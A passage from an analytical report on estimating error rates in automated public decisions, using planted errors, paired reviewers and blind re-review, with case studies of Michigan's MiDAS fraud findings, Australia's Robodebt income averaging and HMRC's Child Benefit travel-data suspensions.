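| Reduced the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Required an amended complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Detection of the most serious defects rose from 73% to 82%, but that is a difference of only one case. The clearest increase was in detecting requests for more money than the original complaint sought. Much of the assistant's benefit came from preventing false alarms. Students who used it reported a blocking defect in 9% of sound cases, half the rate of students who didn't, and they took about a quarter less time per requirement.

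Worledge and colleagues also counted how often the students followed the assistant's bad advice. Students who used the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but students working alone had correctly judged some of the requirements it got wrong. The harm from bad advice was smaller than the benefit from good advice. Quotations probably helped, because checking a quoted date against the page is quicker than finding the date. They are less useful when the assistant has overlooked a page.

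### Planting known errors

Airports routinely use seeded errors to measure how many threats their screeners miss. Their software superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system reveals at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

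*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests at a European airport, where the system was set to add an image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, so the researchers could compare how well screeners detected real and artificial threats. Screeners who scored well on artificial threats were more likely to find the real items. Screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the artificial ones. Some projected images look unrealistic, which can make them easier to spot.

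Scoring individuals takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners and not luck. In the earlier years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. Raising reliability from r to R requires multiplying the number of tests by

R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A reliability of 0.9 is preferable if the score can affect someone's job. This gives (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.9, or about 390 images. An agency that only wants a detection rate for the whole office can pool its reviewers' results and needs far fewer images.

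Suppose an office plants 50 errors and its reviewers find 35. Their detection rate is 70%. If they have also found 140 real errors, the estimated number of real errors is

140 / 0.70 = 200

so they missed about 60. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 55% to 82%, which puts the total anywhere from about 170 to 250.

That calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewers catch only half of the real errors, there are 280 real errors and they missed 140. Using real mistakes as seeds reduces this problem. Evans and colleagues included cancers that an earlier reader had missed but that were visible in hindsight. For an agency, the best seeds may be errors that its own reviewers passed and someone else later caught. But these seeds cannot represent a type of error that nobody has noticed.

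Planting too many defective files can also distort the measurement. If 1,000 files contain 20 real errors, adding 50 defective files raises the share with an error from 2% to nearly 7%, and reviewers may become more alert. Airports welcome this effect because real bombs are extremely rare, but it means the test overstates how well reviewers perform when no files are planted. Evans and colleagues added cancer cases so slowly that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.

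The evidence that seeding improves detection is less certain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each mammogram. Seeding also requires some care with records. The Boston researchers invented patient names and histories for their inserted cases and blocked any official report on them. A benefits office would have to make sure that a planted refusal never produced a real letter.

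### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers can produce an estimate without any planted errors if both check the same files separately. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, a detection rate of 50%. If that rate also holds for errors the first reviewer missed, the second reviewer's 30 errors are half of the total:

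40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), and both missed an estimated 10 more. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, the estimated total of 60 could easily be off by ten in either direction, although the true total cannot be below the 50 they found.

The method assumes that when one reviewer misses an error, the other is no more likely to miss it. This may be roughly true for simple oversights. Wolfe (2024) found that most misses in a basic visual search were random rather than determined by the target's location. The Boston radiologists later found cancers that their service had missed, which also suggests that a second look can catch many such errors.

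The assumption fails when some errors are harder for everybody to find. If there are 50 easy errors that each reviewer finds 80% of the time and 50 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time, two reviewers would each find about 50 errors, with about 34 in common. The estimated total would be 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74 errors, when there are actually 100.

The problem is worse when neither reviewer knows to look for a type of error, because the estimate then leaves out those errors entirely. In the first example, the estimate would still be 60 even if there were another 40 errors of that type. Reviewers who share a training course or a checklist can easily have the same blind spot, as can AI models built in similar ways. Two people using the VA's checklist for automated claims would have agreed closely while missing the same defective letters.

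The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on income and the other on dates, their lists might share only ten errors, and the formula would give 120. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two people are unlikely to make the same unfounded objection. Someone should therefore confirm each finding before it enters the calculation. The reviewers also must not see each other's lists until they finish.

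### Deciding again without seeing the first answer

Re-adjudication is blind if the second reviewer sees the evidence but not the first decision. A reviewer who knew the first decision might look for reasons to agree with it.

Evidence from breast screening suggests that second readers often fail to correct an error when they can see the first opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists an AI system's or another radiologist's marks on mammograms. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 of the readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). Second readers did better with false alarms, dismissing 193 of 394 (49%).

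The 38% is much lower than the share of all cancers in the study that radiologists found when reading alone, which was about 84%. The first opinion may have influenced the second reader, but the gap may also arise because cancers that one reader has missed tend to be difficult. Nobody in the study did a second reading blind, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

In the experiment, second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a person or the AI had gone first, and in 13.6% when they did not. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI. If a reviewer has to see an automated decision at all, telling them that software produced it may therefore be better than concealing its origin.

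Reviewers who know how a case turned out can instead find errors too readily. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers missed at earlier screenings range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that cancer later appeared. An auditor who knows that a claimant won on appeal may likewise be too quick to find a mistake in the original refusal.

Blind re-adjudication produces a list of disagreements, some of which are the reviewer's errors rather than the system's. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who decides the same cases also gets 10% wrong, independently of the system. In ten cases both are wrong and therefore agree. They disagree in 180 cases, and each is wrong in half of them. Reporting every disagreement as a system error would make the system's error rate look nearly twice as high as it is. A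 third person should settle the 180 cases without knowing which answer came from the software. Even if that person made no mistakes, they would find only 90 of the system's 100 errors, because they would not see the ten cases that both the system and the reviewer got wrong.

The Los Angeles researchers used a similar approach to set their reference decisions. Law students working as research assistants assessed each case independently, and the researchers used the majority answer from three readings. Before the majority was taken, agreement between readers ranged from 88% on whether the creditor had sued in time to 100% on simpler requirements. Each reading took about 14 minutes, so three readings took roughly ten times as long as the court's single check. Agencies could do this only for a sample of cases.

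A blind reviewer, who doesn't see the original decision, will miss some faults. Nobody can judge whether a refusal letter explains the refusal without reading the letter, so the reviewer should record a fresh decision first and then open the original. A reviewer who relies on the same false database entry as the system will also repeat its mistake.

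## Averaged income in Michigan and Australia

Governments in Michigan and Australia took a person's total earnings over several months, spread them evenly over the period, and treated the average as the person's income in each week or fortnight. Even when the total was accurate, the average could be wrong for a particular week or fortnight. Michigan used such averages to accuse people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Australia's Robodebt scheme used them to bill welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Michigan later re-adjudicated more than 60,000 closed cases and learned how often it had wronged people who never appealed. In Australia, an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the government kept using it.

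### How an average creates a debt

Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of A$26,000. Her job then ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no income. Software that has only the annual total divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

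The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. On the averaged figure, she should have received

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200

She received A$600, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over 13 fortnights. Robodebt also added a 10% "recovery fee" on the assumption that the recipient was to blame, as the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Her bill is therefore A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

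Suppose a man claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and also reported no income, but earned his whole A$26,000 during those fortnights. At A$2,000 a fortnight he was entitled to nothing, so he owes A$7,800. The software calculates an overpayment of A$5,200, the same as hers. The two have identical annual totals and benefit records, so no calculation from those alone can distinguish their cases without fortnightly pay records.

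Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year. A researcher for the inquiry into Robodebt pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it fails for people with casual or part-time work, and for students, whose academic year spans two Australian tax years. These people are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Before Robodebt, Australian officials seldom averaged incomes, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. When tax data suggested an overpayment, a compliance officer examined the file and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt continued to average incomes but no longer had an officer examine the file.

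### Michigan decides its cases again

Michigan averaged income over each quarter. If a roofer earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job, he was recorded as earning $500 every week, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed unemployment benefits. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated this as evidence of fraud. From October 2013, a $47 million computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) could make a finding of fraud without human involvement. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, Michigan's quadruple penalties were the highest in the country, and many of the accused faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars.

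The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015 and then began to review the old findings. It started with cases that no employee had handled, and reversed 93% of the first batch. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* states that "93% of state unemployment fraud findings were wrong", but the article reports that the state had reviewed only some of the 53,633 flagged cases.

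Later results were lower. The agency published them in two releases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
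| First batch, decided by computer alone | more than 20,000 | 93% |
| With some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All decided by computer alone (final) | 40,195 | 85% |
| All with some staff involvement (final) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% therefore describes one batch of the findings that the computer made alone. If the final total of 40,195 includes that batch, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the rest. Neither release explains why that share was lower, or why the count of computer-only cases grew so much after May. For the whole caseload, the better figure is 70%, which means about 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud.

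The error rate was 85% without staff involvement and 44% with it, but this difference doesn't show that staff involvement halved the rate. The computer referred only some cases to investigators, so the two groups may have differed before any employee opened a file. A fair comparison would have sent cases to investigators at random. Even with staff involved, an error rate of 44% is high, and the reasons for the reversals suggest why staff didn't prevent more errors.

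### Sorting the reversals by cause

In May 2017 the agency gave a reason for each of the 6,872 reversals in the staff-involved group up to that point. The counts here are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,948 |
| Claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,031 |
| Information reached the file after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
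| No overpayment in the first place | 5% | 344 |
| Hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 |

Averaging accounts for nearly three-quarters of the errors. Without the averaging cases, there would have been 1,924 reversals among 9,506 findings, a rate of 20% instead of 47.5%. This table would have led an agency to ban averaging, as the US Department of Labor eventually did, whereas the overall rate alone might have led it to retrain its investigators. Investigators could not have caught the error by working more carefully, because they were following the agency's own practice.

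The code "new information" records what persuaded the reviewer to reverse the finding, but not why the agency had lacked that information. The claimant might never have received a question, or might have answered it by a fax that the computer could not read. The agency gave each reversal only one reason, so the codes don't show which cases had two faults. It published reasons only for this group, so these figures don't show how much averaging contributed to the computer's own 85%.

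A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings that depended on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. The review established that the agency lacked adequate evidence for its accusations. That is the right standard for judging a fraud finding, but it does not show how many claimants were honest.

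In August 2017 the agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the May figures. If the only evidence of an overpayment was an average, the overpayment was as doubtful as the fraud. The agency could be right only if the computer-only cases went wrong for quite different reasons.

### What the appeal judges had already noticed

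Michigan could have found one of those reasons much earlier from its appeals. Claimants can appeal to an administrative law judge, and in spring 2014 the judges began to see accusations that the agency's own records disproved. On April 29, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had truthfully reported quitting his job. The agency had refused him benefits because of that report, but MiDAS evidently did not take it into account.

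In July a second judge wrote that MiDAS could not read "fact-finding information". In January 2015 a third judge found that MiDAS could not read documents in a separate filing system, where the agency had scanned a claimant's faxed form. The agency's consultant had reported in September 2014 that the scanning software was not fully integrated. Records that the agency had moved from its 30-year-old mainframe also caused problems, and staff could no longer retrieve some of them in any form.

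Three judges, each deciding one person's case, had named the same computer system. That cluster should have prompted the agency to check a random sample of fraud findings by hand. A sample of 400 would have measured an error rate of 70% to within about five percentage points. The system kept making fraud findings on its own until August 2015, seven months after the third ruling and 15 months after the first. The agency also had little financial reason to look for errors. Michigan Public reports that the state fund receiving fraud penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million.

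The judges' rulings and the later review show different faults. The rulings that the Free Press collected concern lost or unread documents, while the agency's codes indicate averaging. The newspaper was looking for data problems, which may explain part of the difference. But claimants could also prove a lost or unread document more easily than a wrong average. Someone who kept a copy of a fax can show it to a judge, while disproving an average takes weekly pay records, which even the agency struggled to get from employers. Successful appeals will therefore overrepresent errors that people can easily prove.

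Few of the accused appealed at all. In the final figures, 4,955 cases had gone through appeals and 62,784 had not, so the appeal rate was 7.3%. Appeals alone can therefore say very little about the overall error rate. If W is the number of findings known to be wrong, U the number that nobody has decided again, and N the total, the error rate must lie between

W / N and (W + U) / N

Even if every appeal had succeeded, W would have been 4,955 and U 62,784, which puts the error rate anywhere from 7% to 100%. After the review, W was about 44,100 and only the 4,955 appealed cases remained uncertain, which narrows the range to between 65% and 72%. (This takes the agency's second decisions as correct. It was still reviewing its own work.)

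People may have stayed silent because they were guilty, but also because they never received the accusation or did not understand it. The state's Auditor General found in April 2016 that the agency needed to communicate better with the people it accused of fraud and explain its reasons more clearly, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

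The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds did not cover the consequences of the accusations, which for some people included foreclosure and bankruptcy. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in a class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, after they had waited nearly nine years. Carr describes the settlement in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

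### Australia tests averaging, then adopts it

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran the payments, and Social Services handled policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out its findings chapter by chapter.

Human Services had tested the method before launching it. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% were different. Re-adjudication was most useful at this stage, before anyone had received a bill. No one could reasonably have concluded from this result that averaging was a sound way to calculate a debt. However, the summary omits how large the differences were and how many debts were compared, so the figure cannot show how many people would have owed nothing.

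Lawyers at Social Services also advised in 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation, which based entitlement on fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the method of calculating overpayments would not change.

### 431 rulings that changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decides cases afresh. The tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to Kyrou, and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

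The best-known decision is by Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He asked Human Services to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions. On March 8, 2017, Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

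The department's lawyers reviewed the ruling, found no error and did not appeal, but the department kept averaging other people's income. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually does publish, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out. In May 2018 an official recommended against challenging another ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings it had lost, so each new applicant had to persuade a member who might not know about them.

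The rulings also failed to reach the people in charge. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read Carney's decision. When the department's new secretary, its most senior official, learned of one of his rulings in early 2018, she asked, "Did we make an error?" and the chief counsel told her no. The department had no system for reading tribunal decisions together, so it handled each as a dispute about one person's debt.

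Human Services defended itself by pointing out that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, and about a fifth of the decisions did accept it. If the department sincerely believed those decisions were right, it could have appealed the others and obtained an authoritative answer, but it preferred to leave the disagreement unresolved.

These 545 decisions are almost worthless as statistics. The 79% that went against averaging can't be used to estimate the share of debts that were wrong, because there was only about one decision for every 800 people with an unlawful debt, and people who take a case to a tribunal are hardly typical. The decisions were far more valuable as legal reasoning. Carney's objection did not depend on anything unusual about the person in front of him. It applied to every debt that depended on an average alone, so one sound ruling was evidence about all of them. Selection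 bias distorts an estimate of how often a system errs much more than it distorts a finding about why the system errs.

An agency can use this distinction when it classifies its appeals. If a person won because she found an old payslip, the reversal is evidence about her case and perhaps about how hard payslips are to find. If she won because the tribunal rejected the method, the agency should search for every other decision made with that method.

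### What the Ombudsman's inquiry missed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a better chance than any tribunal member to see the whole pattern. During a public outcry in January 2017, the office opened an inquiry, and it reported in April.

The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that complainants had trouble finding evidence of their pay from several years earlier, and that 21 days to respond was not always fair. (Centrelink is the agency that pays the benefits.) The Ombudsman recommended more help with collecting evidence.

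But the report did not examine whether averaging was lawful, although staff had drafted text on the question. The office did not obtain its own legal advice, and it seems not to have known about the tribunal's rulings. The Royal Commission also found that the report did not adequately address whether the debts were accurate. Human Services was partly to blame, because its officials treated the report's content as negotiable and gave incomplete answers. The Ombudsman had powers to compel better answers but was reluctant to use them.

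The Royal Commission concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Officials told a later minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately. An agency can easily present an audit of its letters and deadlines as approval of its calculations. Auditors can make this harder by listing on the first page what they did not test.

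The Ombudsman nearly raised the legal question again in 2019, in a section of a draft follow-up report. It removed the section on March 13 after Human Services objected that its legal position was "not uncertain". Two weeks later, the department received draft advice from the government's lawyers that a woman suing over averaging had good prospects, but it did not tell the Ombudsman.

### Could people correct their records?

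The main defence of Robodebt was that the first letter told people about a discrepancy and invited them to explain it before they were billed. Officials said that averaging was a "last resort", used when nobody supplied better information. The chief counsel made the legal argument that the department could rely on the best available evidence.

The defence has some basis, because many people did correct their records. In one version of the scheme, about 48% of those who received a first letter ended up without a debt. Many of them would presumably have received a bill if they had not been invited to respond.

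However, the scheme used averaging too often for it to have been a last resort. Across the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, it did so in between 52% and 66% of the debts. In most cases, then, inviting people to provide evidence had not produced what the law required. The worker in the earlier example would need payslips for a job she might have left years ago, from an employer who might have closed. Someone who was ill or homeless, or who had moved and missed the letter, would be less likely to manage it. The process therefore depended on people's ability to produce documents, which is a poor guide to whether they owed money.

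Human Services had the power to request the records from employers, and its compliance officers had often done so before. It chose not to under the automated scheme, which saved staff time by shifting the work to recipients. The defence also fails in law, because the best available evidence must still be good enough to support the decision, and an annual average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

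The department could have tested averaging directly at any time by drawing a random sample of people who never replied, obtaining their pay records from employers, and comparing their true debts with those calculated from averaged income. Its 2014 comparison had already suggested what such a test would find.

### How lawsuits ended the scheme

On February 4, 2019, a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later, Human Services recalculated it. In June, Deanna Amato brought a similar case. The Royal Commission found that in both cases, the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful, much as it had avoided appealing to the tribunal's second tier.

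A court case was even harder to contain than a tribunal hearing, because the government needed legal advice to defend it. The draft advice in March recommended asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. Human Services took five months to send him the question. His opinion arrived on September 24, and the minister did not see it until October 29. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The minister announced on November 19 that the government would stop raising debts solely from averages, and the scheme closed completely in June 2020.

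According to the Federal Court's June 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed a total of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. So 88% paid something, whether or not they owed it. Many had little choice, since the government could deduct the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. As with silence in Michigan, payment did not show that the decision was right.

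Some of the 433,000 people probably did owe money. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, when staff recalculated them from better evidence, were at least as large as the sum already recovered. The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts without having to establish how many people were in this position. That was the right remedy for an unlawful method, but unlike Michigan's slower review, it did not produce an error rate, so the number of people who owed nothing remains unknown.

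The scheme also lost money. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the latest compensation.

A first class action settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, some of which supported allegations that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. Two recipients sought to reopen the case, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says that the lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments by March 2027, with A$1,750 going to most people who had repaid money and A$1,000 to others who can show a loss. People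 who want an individual assessment will have to wait until mid-2028.

About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29% of those with unlawful debts. Most did not register, even though the government had written to eligible people, registering involved no accusation, and they could receive money. An agency that waits for people to complain about a hostile and confusing debt letter should expect to hear from far fewer.

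### Making a tribunal report what it sees

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's replacement publish such decisions. It also suggested giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

Kyrou said the bill creating the new tribunal would put part of this into law. The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in the caseload and publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decision other members have to consider, and the tribunal can compel an agency to attend. Kyrou thought that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

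That may be optimistic. He conceded that an agency could avoid the panel's decision by offering to settle, and Human Services had shown in court that it would fix one person's debt to protect the method. The tribunal should therefore count the cases that agencies settle or abandon, grouped by the issue in dispute, as well as those it decides. If an agency gives way to 50 people who challenge the same calculation, there may be no ruling to publish, but the count would still show the pattern. The reforms also depend on people appealing. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy reports some 800 formal requests for review within about five months involving a newer tool that sets older Australians' home-care funding, and the Ombudsman is investigating.

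## UK Child Benefit and travel records: the limits of a pilot

Australia used income averaging despite a bad test result. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), was proud of the result when it tested a scheme for finding Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad, but it changed the scheme before launching it. Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 families because airline records suggested that they had left the country, although about 14,400 of those families were entitled to the money.

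Child Benefit goes to around 6.9 million families and now pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16. Payments can therefore continue for years after a family emigrates. To find such families, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office matched them with passenger information from airlines and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

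The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, published the main account of what followed, *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, on June 24, 2026. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because an employee suspended each payment. But employees did this at the start of the enquiry, before the claimant had a chance to answer, so the travel-data match largely determined the decision to suspend.

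### What the pilot measured

The law that allowed the two departments to share data required them to run a pilot first. It ran from March to December 2024.

| Stage of the pilot | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Random sample sent to the Home Office | 200,000 |
| Matches (apparent absence of 12 weeks or more) | 4,262 |
| Removed for miscellaneous reasons, such as a claimant who had died | 79 |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 |
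| Removed because payroll records showed a continuing UK job | 527 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 |
| Found eligible | 1,411 |

HMRC found that 61% of the people it suspended were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for stopping payments immediately. The other 39% were wrongly suspended, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points.

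One aim of the pilot was to learn how claimants experienced the process, but HMRC measured performance by the number of matches, the number of suspected frauds, the losses prevented, and confirmed frauds as a share of cases opened. None of these measures counted a wrongful suspension as a fault. The share of confirmed frauds does fall when wrongful suspensions rise, but HMRC compared it with schemes in which half of the enquiries found nothing wrong. By that standard, the pilot would have looked normal even if half of its suspensions had been wrongful.

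Because the sample was random, HMRC could project the results to all 6.9 million families by multiplying them by 34.5. This gives about 77,000 ineligible claimants, up from 2,245 in the sample, and about 49,000 wrongful suspensions, up from 1,411. The first figure is close to the 75,000 incorrect claims that HMRC assumed when it forecast five years of savings. In its equality assessment, HMRC acknowledged that the scheme would catch some eligible people, but estimated that they would be less than 1% of all recipients and described the effect as a "small additional administrational burden". The estimate was right, since 49,000 is 0.7% of 6.9 million, but counting the errors as a share of all recipients made the scheme look almost harmless when two in five suspensions were wrong.

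HMRC investigated only people whom the travel data had flagged, so the pilot did not show how many emigrants the data missed. HMRC also ended payments to anyone who did not reply, so the 2,245 include an unknown number of people who lost their payments because they did not reply.

### Three changes after the test

HMRC presented the results in April 2025 to the cross-government board that oversees this kind of data sharing. In May, HMRC's operational, analytical and policy staff changed the process at a workshop. The board gave its final approval in July without hearing about the changes. No rule required HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, and the board's remit did not extend to how HMRC handled its enquiries. Still, the board relied on evidence from a process that HMRC had already decided to alter.

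The most damaging change was moving the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after HMRC had stopped the payment. Reading payroll records takes judgement, because a pension can look like a wage and a company director can be on a UK payroll while living abroad. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, and HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

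HMRC could have estimated the effect from the pilot's own results. Without the check, it would have suspended the 527 people with UK jobs as well as the 1,411 other eligible claimants:

(1,411 + 527) / 4,183 = 46%

The share of wrongful suspensions would therefore have risen from 39% to 46%. In the rollout it was about 60%, so the missing check cannot be the whole explanation.

The workshop also approved a new form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information about people who could still claim under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The new form had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with five pages and 14 questions in the pilot's form. HMRC did not test the new form, and believes that most of the claimants received it. A form like this can distort the results, because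 if an eligible parent gives up partway through and never replies, HMRC records an ineligible claim and a saving.

The third change was unplanned. The pilot had searched for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office data for the rollout covered five years. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as before. A stable match rate is a poor test of whether a search has changed, since different people can make up the same share. Checking the departure dates would have exposed the error at once. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that some letters asked about holidays from up to three years earlier. The longer window also flagged parents whose child had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

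### Journeys missing from the data

The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not establish where someone lived. The records list everyone due to fly, including passengers who cancelled or missed the flight. According to The Detail, one woman lost her Child Benefit over a flight she missed when her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Another was in intensive care with sepsis when she was supposedly leaving for Portugal.

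HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The same was true of people who flew out of Northern Ireland, flew back to Dublin and crossed the open land border.

All these gaps existed during the pilot. The payroll check hid some of them by removing people who were obviously working in the UK, but 1,411 eligible people still had their benefit suspended. HMRC could have recorded why the data had flagged each person, much as Michigan coded its reversals by cause. Reviewing a few dozen files would probably have revealed the cancelled flights and the ferries.

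### Were there too few cases from Northern Ireland?

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, gave a different reason why the pilot missed the Irish problem. According to the transcript of the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), he told MPs that the pilot had examined "probably only 140 cases" from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for the pattern to show.

The number is plausible. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told the committee in a letter that 826 of the rollout's 23,800 cases, or 3.5%, came from Northern Ireland. The same share of the pilot would be about 145 of its 4,183 matches and 127 of its 3,656 suspensions.

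A sample of 127 cases is large enough to detect a much higher rate of eligibility in Northern Ireland. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 people there (90%) turned out to be eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. If Northern Ireland had matched the pilot's overall rate of 39%, about 49 of its 127 suspended claimants would have been eligible, and chance alone would rarely have produced fewer than 38 or more than 60. At a rate of 90%, 114 would have been eligible. The payroll check would have removed some of those people first, but even a rate of 60%, or 76 people, would have stood out.

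Even ten cases can reveal a difference this large. If 90% of a group is eligible, ten cases will include at least eight eligible people 93% of the time. At the pilot's overall rate, ten cases would include that many only about 1% of the time. An agency that compares many small groups will get some false alarms, but checking each one only requires reviewing ten files again.

The pilot therefore failed because of its analysis, not its sample size. It seems that nobody sorted the results by where people lived, which was the necessary step. HMRC had trouble counting these claimants even after the scandal broke. In January, the minister responsible, Dan Tomlinson, told Parliament that the rollout included 346 of them, fewer than half the real number (*Child Benefit*, 2026).

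A pilot includes too few cases to reliably detect faults that arise only in very rare circumstances. A fault that affects one claimant in 100,000 would appear about twice in a sample of 200,000, although it would affect about 70 families nationally.

### Why the published rates disagree

HMRC and the auditors have published several figures for what share of the 23,794 families were eligible, including 63%, 71% and 59%. This table compares the numbers first published with the revised series in Marks's letter of September 2026. The percentages are shares of all cases opened.

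| Date | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, revised | Ineligible, revised | Still open, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 (11%) | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
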